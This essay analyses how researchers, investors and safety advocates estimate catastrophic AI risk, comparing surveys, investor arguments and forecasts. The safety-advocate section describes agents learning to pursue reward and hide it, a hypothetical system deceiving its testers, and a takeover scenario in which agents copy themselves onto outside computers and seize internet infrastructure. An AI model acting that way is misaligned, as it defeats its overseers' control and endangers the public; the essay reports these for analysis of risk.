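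The next wave, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, under a title that sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" (AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). According to the blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, over half of the respondents now gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority. Alexander stresses that most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation. If so, a wish to promote a product cannot explain their answers.

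The typical estimate was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. However, AI Impacts used four versions of the question in 2023, and one of them already produced a median of 10%. The 2024 result could therefore reflect a real increase, or it could be roughly what the same wording would have produced a year earlier.

Neither figure measures risk over five years. One of the 2023 versions covered the next 100 years and had a median of about 5%. Spread evenly over the century, that would be about 0.25% in the first five years, although, as with Hubinger's estimate, much of the danger may come early.

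### How both results can come from the same people

Ten hypothetical researchers answer both questions, first naming their biggest worry and then estimating the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

| Researcher | Greatest worry | Chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|
| A | Criminals using AI | 0% |
| B | Hype | 1% |
| C | Misinformation | 2% |
| D | Biased decisions | 5% |
| E | Job losses | 10% |
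| F | Misinformation | 10% |
| G | Careless use | 10% |
| H | Criminals using AI | 15% |
| I | Power of a few companies | 20% |
| J | Job losses | 30% |

None of the ten names extinction as the greatest worry, which is as close to 3.4% as a group of ten can get. Six, E to J, put its probability at 10% or more. A newspaper could report these same ten people's views as "researchers dismiss extinction", using the first result, or as "most researchers see a serious chance of extinction", using the second.

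J's answers have ordinary explanations, though they may look strange. J might expect mass unemployment within five years and extinction, if it comes, much later. J might teach students who already can't find work. People also tend to worry about things they see every week and can do something about.

The two answers are also independent. If all ten researchers had put the chance of extinction at zero, their list of greatest worries could have been the same. The UCL result therefore can't show that researchers think extinction unlikely. Karanam goes too far in the team's own popular account, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey suggests only that very few researchers are concerned about extinction *above everything else*.

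A sceptic could still doubt that researchers mean the probabilities they give. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, which is far worse than any plausible harm from misinformation. Somebody who took a 10% estimate that seriously would surely name extinction first. Since so few researchers did, perhaps many of the probabilities are round numbers that people gave only because the survey asked for them. It is equally possible that people hold such estimates sincerely but don't let them govern their feelings, much as smokers can know the odds of lung cancer and worry more about money. Deciding between these explanations would require asking the same people both questions and then looking at what they do.

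The optimism in the UCL survey is easier to reconcile with a high probability of disaster, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of cured diseases and cheap energy may well say that the benefits outweigh the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which the largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Scientists were also much less likely than the public to be sceptical of AI.

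### Disputes over asking for a probability

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. In the UCL survey, about half of the respondents did not agree that AGI is inevitable. In another survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, 76% thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely to produce AGI.

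O'Donovan and colleagues object instead that the survey treats researchers as if their expertise gave them special insight into the future. Knowing how to train a neural network does not obviously make anyone good at predicting how governments, companies and criminals will behave over a century. The critics also think that asking for a probability leaves no room for someone who sees the risks of AI in other terms, and they note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

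Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more, and that this finding is robust because it does not depend on one loaded question. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey gave two estimates of the chance of outcomes like extinction. Across the four versions of the question, three medians were 5% and one was 10%.

Asking the question in four versions addresses the worry that an unlucky phrase produced the number. It does less to address Dietterich's objection that the survey prompts people to consider extinction in the first place, because all four versions do so. A respondent who had never thought about extinction might write 5% each time to be safe. But an open question about researchers' worries would not show how probable they think extinction is. Finding that out requires asking them directly, and the answers should be treated as rough.

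The 2023 results also show how much wording matters. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible *task* by 2047, but they put the date for machines being able to take over every *occupation* at 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. Perhaps people who think about occupations imagine a particular surgeon or teacher and all the obstacles to replacing them. Since changing one noun can shift answers this much, it would be unwise to read much into the gap between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction.

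Low response rates are another problem. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, pointed out that only 15% of those invited took part and suspected that researchers who don't fear AI had ignored the email. Grace and colleagues checked for such bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes a skewed mix of groups less likely, but the worried researchers within each group may still have been more likely to reply.

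If half of the 15% who took part gave an estimate of 5% or more, they were 7.5% of everyone invited. The true share among everyone invited would be 7.5% if all the others would have given lower estimates, and 92.5% if all of them would have given estimates of 5% or more. It is very unlikely to be near either end, but the survey alone isn't enough to determine where in between it lies. The UCL survey's response rate was even lower, at 7.6%, so nonresponse is at least as strong a reason to doubt its 3.4% figure as it is to doubt the AI Impacts figure.

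### Whether opinion has moved since 2024

Both surveys predate the models and incidents of 2026, and estimates in this field can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves of the AI Impacts survey, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Alexander guesses that estimates of extinction risk would be higher today, but gives no newer figures.

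More than half of the AI researchers in the most recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The nearest comparison from 2024 is the UCL survey, in which about four in ten respondents disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025).

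Someone who is content with the present speed could still disagree with "as quickly as possible", so wanting to slow down or stop is a stronger position. If researchers had not changed their minds, fewer of them should have wanted to slow down or stop in 2026 than disagreed with "as quickly as possible" in 2024. Instead more did, which points to a real shift towards caution.

It is unclear how large the shift is. The 2024 statement covered all AI, including medical tools that many researchers want soon, while the 2026 result is about frontier AI only, so the same person could want AI in general to move faster and frontier AI to stop. The 2026 figure also combines people who want a slightly slower pace with people who want a halt. The comparison is also sound only if the two surveys recruited similar people, because a 2026 sample with more safety researchers could produce the same increase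 without anyone having changed their mind. For now, it is plausible that most researchers want a slowdown, but the evidence is stronger that most of them thought in 2024 that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

### Forecasts for 2030

How soon researchers expect danger depends partly on how fast they think AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it uses to survey the same experts about this repeatedly, so that changes in opinion can't come from a change of sample. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests.

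In spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with an 80% success rate, on a test by the evaluation organisation METR. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The public expects much slower progress than experts do but is more negative about AI in surveys, so its fear of AI evidently doesn't depend on expecting AI to become highly capable soon.

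The groups agreed closely about the near future. When the survey began in April, the best model could handle tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. If progress continued at the rate each forecast implies, AI would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. The experts' date of 2030 and the public's date of 2037 therefore suggest that both groups expected progress to slow, or that they answered the two questions without comparing their answers.

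Progress so far fits the faster forecasts better. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their success rate may have been below 80%, but the milestone no longer looks four years away.

Experts on the LEAP panel estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose a scenario of rapid AI progress as the one closest to reality. Their average estimate was 23%. This result has been widely repeated in a misleading form. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), for example, reported that the average expert gave "only a 23% chance" that the scenario would come true by 2030.

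A share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that everyone will recognise it if it happens. That expert predicts an average vote of 23%. Another expert gives rapid progress no chance but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge the outcome, and so also answers 23%. A critic writing as titotal pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its report and its forum post, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected figure still indicates that most experts doubted rapid progress by 2030, but it doesn't show how strongly.

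Experts also disagree more than the averages show. Wladawsky-Berger lists forecasts of whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Each of these mathematics problems carries a $1 million prize. The top quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and the bottom quarter at 30%. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, 14 years before the forecast's deadline. This one success doesn't show that the optimists will be right about everything else, nor does it refute someone who gave a 30% chance. But both this case and the software forecasts point to faster progress, so estimates of risk that assume slow progress, including some from 2024, should be reexamined.

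## How investors judge the risk

Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Peck asked people on Wall Street whether they cared about an AI apocalypse (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said "No", adding that whether a company might end civilisation "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings".

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, thought it significant that Anthropic's own founder had estimated the odds of disaster. As an investor, though, he was far less worried about the end of humanity than about "operational or security failures with real financial consequences". He compared such failures to the one at CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024 and wiped out a good part of the company's market value. CrowdStrike's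 customers got their machines running again, and its shares recovered within a year. Anyone who makes this comparison is assuming that AI failures will be expensive but recoverable, which Coxon rejects.

Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said investors were concentrating on revenue because AI companies had grown so fast. He thought danger could even help those companies, because a bank threatened by powerful AI would have to buy AI to defend itself, an expense that had been optional. This reasoning works for threats that customers can buy protection against, such as cyberattacks. It is much weaker for loss of control, because the AI the bank buys could itself be the threat. A frightened government might also restrict AI instead of buying more.

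Paul Kedrosky, an investor, described investors as "all over the map". Some fear that talk of doom will lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute everyone else's shares.

An investor could think extinction quite likely and still never mention it in a meeting. Someone who fears a recession can buy government bonds, but no investment pays out after extinction. Shares in the most careful developer and the most reckless one would be equally worthless, so the probability of extinction doesn't help an analyst choose between them. This reasoning applies only to outcomes that nobody would survive. The internet-wide botnet that Dario Amodei fears, for example, would leave some companies much worse off than others, so ignoring it would be an ordinary investing mistake.

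### From an AI failure to a share price

Before Anthropic's listing, Lauricella asked Harrison Rolfes of the data company PitchBook what "rogue" models meant for shareholders (*Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*). Rolfes called them a real investment risk, but an operational one, and said the risk grows as companies give agents more autonomy and access to real systems. He expected the damage to take the form of legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers.

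An analyst can estimate each of these in dollars. For example, an imaginary AI developer makes a profit of $3 billion a year, and investors value it at 20 times that, or $60 billion. Then one of its agents deletes the records of several hundred business customers.

| Effect | Cost | Effect on the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| Customers sue and the company settles | $300 million, once | $0.3 billion |
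| Regulators demand outside audits | $100 million a year | $2 billion |
| The company monitors its agents more closely | $200 million a year | $4 billion |
| The next model comes out six months late | $250 million, once | $0.25 billion |
| Some customers move to a rival | $300 million a year | $6 billion |

The company loses $12.55 billion of its value, or about 21%. Lost customers account for nearly half of the loss, because investors were paying for many years of those customers' business. The lawsuits account for only about 2%, though they would probably get the headlines. Rolfes similarly named keeping customers' trust as one of Anthropic's main hurdles, behind only computing power and energy. He did not consider regulation much of a hurdle.

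Before a failure happens, the analyst also multiplies the loss by its probability. If the probability is 5%, the expected loss is about $630 million, or 1% of the company's value. Investors can therefore take such a failure seriously and still pay almost full price for the shares.

The same arithmetic limits how much safety shareholders will want. A safeguard that cut the probability from 5% to 2% would be worth about $375 million to them, so on this calculation they should oppose it if it cost $500 million. Rolfes advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models. The table also omits people who are harmed but neither sue nor buy anything. If criminals use the model to defraud pensioners and nobody traces the crime to the developer, the company's value does not change.

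### Overvaluation, company failure and harm to society

Investors who say they are worried about AI may mean that AI shares cost too much, that a particular company will fail, or that AI will damage society. People often confuse these worries, although each calls for a different response.

| Worry | Example | What an investor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | AI works, but earns less than buyers of the shares expected | Sell, or wait for a lower price |
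| A company's failure | An agent destroys customers' records and they move to a rival | Own the rival too |
| Harm to society | Fraud makes people afraid to bank or shop online, and sales fall across the economy | Press companies and governments to prevent it |

Investors can lose money on an overvalued AI company even if its models cause no accidents. Before the listing, reports suggested that Anthropic would seek a valuation of $2 trillion, about ten times its projected revenue for 2028. Rolfes estimated the company's margin at 44% and thought it would have to reach 70% to justify that price. If the margin stayed at 44%, the same revenue would produce 37% less profit than at 70%. Shares priced in proportion to that profit would be worth $1.26 trillion, and buyers would have lost about $740 billion.

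Professional investors have worried a great deal about overvaluation. Bank of America regularly asks fund managers to name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would badly damage markets. In November 2025, 45% named an AI bubble, according to investingLive's *BofA FMS* (2025). Cingari's *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows* (2026) reported that in February 2026 nearly a third of 190 managers said companies were overinvesting, the highest share in records going back to 2005, although the same managers were "uber-bullish" about markets in general. Among investors in higher-rated corporate debt, the share who called an AI bubble their top concern rose from 9% in December to 23% in February, according to Bloomberg's *‘AI Bubble’ Becomes Credit’s Biggest Scare, BofA Survey Shows* (2026).

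Fear of an AI bubble among fund managers rose by more than 400% between April and June (Dew, 2026, *AI bubble fears skyrocket 400% for fund managers*). Fewer than 20% of managers must therefore have named a bubble in April, which means the share had fallen by more than half since November. Swings this large probably reflect the mood of the market more than new information about the technology.

These surveys are sometimes a poor guide to AI risk for another reason. A bubble bursts when AI turns out to be less useful or profitable than investors hoped, whereas safety advocates mostly fear AI that is more capable than people can handle. A fund manager who names an AI bubble as the biggest danger may therefore disagree completely with safety advocates about where the technology is going.

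### What investors want companies to spend on safety

The American nonprofit Just Capital asks investors, executives and the public about harm to society more directly. In the autumn of 2025, most investors and most of the public said companies should spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on safety, while executives more often planned to spend between 1% and 5%, according to Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025). Two further rounds followed:

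| When | Investors who wanted more than 5% | Public who wanted more than 5% | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 57% | A majority | More likely to plan 1–5% |
| January 2026 | 49% | 59% | 30% wanted more than 5% |
| April 2026 | 56% | 59% | 54% favoured up to 5% |

Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) gives the January figures and the exact share of investors in the autumn, and its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) gives the April figures. Only about 100 investors answered each time, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points and the dip in January may be chance. The investors in the first group were also all attending a charity's investment conference, whereas a research firm recruited the later groups. The 29-point gap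 between executives and the public in January is too large to explain by chance.

The executives work in organisations with at least 500 employees across many industries, so their answers are mostly about companies that use AI, not companies that build it. Leading developers had not disclosed what they spend on safety when Just Capital (2025) announced its first results. The announcement put 5% of AI spending at "hundreds of billions" of dollars, which must be too high, because companies would have to spend $4 trillion on AI for 5% to reach even $200 billion.

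Investors who want more spending on safety are mostly thinking of misuse. In the first survey, 66% of them chose disinformation as one of the two most threatening safety risks, 64% chose malicious use, and only 12% chose loss of control. This supports Sarma's account of what comes up in meetings, and it comes from a larger, though still small, group.

In April 2026, however, 82% of investors expected AI to worsen unemployment, compared with about 58% of the public. Yet 76% of investors thought AI would be good for society overall within five years, as did 70% of the public. The true gap in optimism is probably wider, because the survey left out members of the public who neither used AI nor wanted to learn about it.

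Investors' optimism had fallen 18 points from 94% in January, a drop too large to be due to chance. Just Capital suggests that recent events had alarmed them, including Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release, and reports of autonomous agents leaking data. That is plausible, though investors were not asked why they had changed their minds. In January, 79% of investors wanted more oversight of AI than social media had received, compared with 59% of the public. Regulation can suit investors who want predictable rules and don't want careful companies to lose business to careless ones.

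### Venture investors for and against precaution

Many venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, say that safety is good for business. Reframe Venture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute, which promote responsible investing, worked with more than 200 funds through events and research, but only 56 investors answered their survey (Fehlinger, 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). Of these, 73% thought that companies with more responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83% of those with over five years' experience.

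ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports that only 14% of the investors surveyed, about eight people, rated their firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house. Most (84%) were concerned about AI "disempowering" its users, which in context means people losing agency in their work and daily lives, not a machine takeover. Investors who already care about responsible AI were probably more likely to take part, so the results can't represent venture capital as a whole. If these investors favour safety because it attracts customers, they have less reason to favour it where customers can't see the harm.

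Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks precaution is a greater danger than AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) starts from the fact that more intelligent people tend to do better in almost every part of life. He argues that AI can add to everyone's intelligence and so speed up medicine, science and economic growth, which makes developing it "a moral obligation". In a manifesto a few months later, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder (Fortune (2023)).

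Andreessen is right that delay has victims, even if nobody can name them, but their number has to be weighed against the lives saved by reducing the risk of extinction. If AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean a million deaths that AI could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one in 8,000 would save the same number on average. If the delay lowered it by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight times as many lives as it lost. The argument against delay therefore works only if the risk is close to zero or delay would not reduce it.

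Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it no more wants to kill than a toaster does. This refutes the idea that machines will come to life and hate us, but not the more common worry that software will pursue a goal by means nobody intended. Software can pursue a goal without being alive, as a chess program does when it reliably works towards checkmate.

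He also asks what evidence could prove the pessimists wrong. That is a fair challenge to anyone who gives a P(doom) without a date, but it has less force against Amodei's botnet forecast, which has a deadline.

Andreessen also argues that the greatest risk is that China, not the United States and its allies, comes to dominate AI. If American companies slow down alone, others may still build dangerous systems, and an authoritarian government may own them. That is a strong argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't rule out the kind of joint agreement proposed by Amodei, who shares the fear.

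Of the objections to regulation, its cost to startups concerns venture firms most directly. In *The Precautionary Empire*, written for a16z, McCune (2025) argues that regulation protects large companies from competition. A $2 million audit is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but it could put a company of five people out of business. McCune points out that more than a thousand small American banks closed after Congress tightened financial rules in 2010, while the biggest banks grew. However, the number of small banks had already been falling for decades, so the rules can't explain all of the closures. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, add that differing state laws make it harder for startups to compete with large platforms.

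Lawmakers could exempt small companies, since few of them can afford to train a frontier model. McCune replies that exemptions can fail. Some versions of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, would have affected individual coders and hobbyists, he says, although its supporters said it was aimed at the largest models. He would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it, and make regulators prove that a rule is necessary. This approach would protect many startups, but it would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face during testing.

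### Why diversified, long-term owners have more at stake

A venture fund can lose only what it invested in a company, while one great success can pay for many failures. If a start-up harms outsiders, others bear most of the loss. A pension fund that holds shares across the whole economy is more likely to bear some of it.

If an AI developer makes an extra $2 billion by skipping a safeguard, and the resulting fraud and outages cost other listed companies $10 billion, an investor who owns 1% of the developer and nothing else gains $20 million. A pension fund that owns 1% of every listed company also gains $20 million from the developer but loses $100 million on its other shares, so it is $80 million worse off and should want the safeguard. Selling its shares in the developer wouldn't protect the fund, because the damage would still reach everything else it owns. The fund also has to pay pensions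 for decades, so harm that appears slowly still matters to it.

Many investors don't realise how much they have invested in AI. *Investor Survey* (McNurney, July 2026) found that many believed their exposure to AI was modest or nonexistent. Yet according to Caldecott, seven companies closely tied to AI, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index, which many global funds track.

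He separates the chance that AI investments lose value from the chance that AI seriously harms society, and describes four futures in which both, one or neither happens. In the one he calls "Gilded Cage", AI spreads, does serious harm and leaves a two-tier economy, but AI investments keep their value. In "Luddite", regulation, a public backlash and poor returns hold AI back, which hurts the industry but spares society. Someone who owns only AI shares should prefer Gilded Cage. A pension fund may well do better under Luddite, depending on how much of its money is in AI and how far the harm spreads to its other investments.

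A fund with a reason to care may still not act. If it spends $5 million persuading the developer to keep the safeguard, every other diversified investor benefits without paying, so each may wait for another to go first. Investors can avoid this problem by acting together. In October 2026, a coalition with more than $11 trillion in assets published joint expectations of companies, including board oversight of AI and assessments of its effects. Caldecott thought the statement was important but noted that it left out the questions on which investors disagree, such as whether the most capable models should be open and who should pay when AI replaces workers.

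He therefore wants investors to write down what they believe about AI before they decide what to ask of companies. He and his colleagues suggest fifteen questions, including whether progress should slow down and whether developers should accept independent audits. Each has two possible answers, which allows 32,768 sets of beliefs, although in practice certain answers tend to go together. Written beliefs can guide how a fund votes at shareholder meetings, which companies it refuses to own and what it tells the managers it hires.

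That last use may matter most, because the people at a fund who discuss AI's effects on society often don't choose which shares it buys. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gathered views from 62 institutional investors at roundtables. Most of those attending came from stewardship teams, which question companies about their conduct and vote on shareholder resolutions. A stewardship team can ask a developer for stronger safeguards while a portfolio manager at the same fund buys the developer's stock for its growth.

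## How safety researchers and advocates judge the risk

Safety advocates worry most about failures that nobody could recover from, which investors therefore leave out of their calculations. In May 2023, AI scientists, executives and other public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center, a non-profit, wanted to make such fears easier to voice and to show how many prominent people shared them. The sentence contains no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. By the autumn of 2026, some safety researchers were giving odds for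 the next twelve months.

### The argument for catastrophe within a few years

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, wrote of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He was explaining why he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Christiano had also co-written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

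His argument, including what he added in a November interview, has four steps:

1. **AI takes over AI research.** OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Within six months of full automation, AI that keeps improving its successors could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.
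2. **The systems become harder to check.** Developers train agents by rewarding them for good results. An agent may learn to pursue the reward itself, or something that usually goes along with it, and to cover its tracks when people would object. Faster progress makes this problem harder to solve and raises the cost of failing.
3. **Competition leaves little time for testing.** A company that stops to investigate a worrying result loses ground to its rivals. If its security is weak, someone may also steal the system and carry on without the investigation.
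4. **The failure may be permanent.** Christiano expects that people would lose control of a superintelligence for good if they built it without better alignment methods, and that "most people could die".

Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, retells Christiano's scenario for the last step. In it, a swarm of agents takes over the company that built it and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of copies then seize the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the US government. Häggström had already shortened his timeline for AI progress, and the interview led him to shorten it further. His agreement is therefore not independent evidence, and the same is true of much agreement in a small field whose members read one another closely.

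The first step is the easiest to doubt. Christiano himself calls the evidence for a self-reinforcing loop "very uncertain". Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for it. If progress stayed slow enough for people to examine each new generation of models, the second and third steps would be much less convincing. But AI can cause a catastrophe without any of these steps. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists loss of control, but also people using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a few people using it to gain extreme power.

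In a footnote, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that he hadn't based the numbers on a precise model. He evidently expects the risk to grow, since it would have to average about 6% in each of the second and third years to bring the total to 15%.

On 16 November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). Those words would also fit his estimate of 4% from ten weeks earlier, which is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%, so headlines that reported "about 10%" don't show that his estimate more than doubled. He did become more worried, though. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's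 systems had produced in about a month. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

### The Summit on Existential Security survey

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk, surveyed attendees in advance and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because nine people gave 70% or more. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

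The survey defined human-level AI as a system that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave such a system a 50% chance of existing by 2033. Among the 48 who answered a further question, the median respondent gave it a 25% chance of existing by 2030.

These people are well informed, but most of them chose the field because they already thought AI was dangerous, which probably pushes the estimates up. The guest list may also have pushed them down. One critic complained that it favoured a particular circle within the field. If so, it may have left out some of the most pessimistic groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is also unclear whether attendees who kept their answers private were more or less worried than the 59.

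The 25% estimate covers the period to 2100. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 2% over five years. Most respondents probably expect more of the danger to come after human-level AI arrives, which the median respondent thought would come just after the five-year period. Someone who gives such AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, and a 25% chance of ending in disaster, should put the risk by 2030 at about 6%, or lower if the disaster might not follow immediately.

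The question also covered every cause of extinction, and one respondent was thinking mainly of events such as nuclear war. Others disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely and not necessarily bad. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the probability that AI kills everyone, which is how some people interpret any P(doom).

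### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a wider group about a shorter period. In late 2025 they recruited 272 AI experts from around the world for a Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds. After each of the three rounds, the experts could read one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements caused by misread definitions.

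Not all the participants were safety advocates, and some may have worked for organisations with a commercial or political interest in AI. Many participants became co-authors of the paper. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

Saeri and colleagues rightly describe the experts' choices as "dispersion rather than consensus". Each expert chose, from 24 risks, the three that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Of the experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power, and 22.1% disinformation. Dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality followed, at 21.6% each. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, so experts chose the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict. The margin of error is at least five percentage points, so the order of the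 top five could easily be different in another sample.

The experts also estimated the chance that each risk within their own expertise would cause a catastrophe within five years. If companies and governments carried on as before, they put that chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. They thought cheap and practical precautions would lower that to 12% and reduce the other risks too, but would not bring any of the 24 below 5%.

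These alarming numbers rest on a broad definition of "catastrophe", which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if the financial losses were large enough. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The experts also rated the risks they specialise in, which may have raised their estimates, since people rarely specialise in a danger they think is trivial.

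Combining the 18 estimates would be a mistake because the risks overlap. A single attack with an AI-designed virus could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each were 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

### Disagreements among safety advocates

Some people in the field are far more pessimistic than Christiano. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that governments must halt the development of superintelligence, and reports that MIRI's research leaders would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response soon. They give no date, so this figure can't be compared directly with Christiano's 15% over three years. Christiano and MIRI's research leaders both think the present course is unacceptable, but he sees more ways for it to end well.

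One of those ways is for AI systems to solve the alignment problem themselves during the period of rapid progress. Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, so he has to hope for something new. People at the Summit argued about whether leaving alignment research to AI is a real strategy or only a hope. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a broader survey of 111 AI experts, found a similar divide between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

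Advocates also disagree about what to pause, and when. MIRI wants governments to stop the whole enterprise. Christiano wants the leading companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks that would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin reports that he acknowledged few people share his view.

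He favors pausing early because theft could make a later pause useless. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its rivals when it catches its newest system deceiving the people who test it. The company can spend most of those nine months working on the problem and still be ahead, unless someone else has the system. If a foreign government has stolen it, the lead is already gone, and that government can keep developing the system without fixing anything.

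An early pause has a similar weakness, because a 12-month effort to improve security would outlast a nine-month lead. Christiano's partial answer is that new algorithms spread to competitors even without theft, so rivals who depend on the leaders' ideas would also slow down if the leaders stopped producing them. This argument is weaker for rivals who do strong research of their own. Christiano also wrote in September that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

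Many people at the Summit seem to agree that the main obstacles are now political. They favoured advocacy, policy and corporate campaigns when asked to name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14 fields, with 15%. Some may have left it out because they believe it already gets a larger share of the money, not because they think the technical problem is solved.

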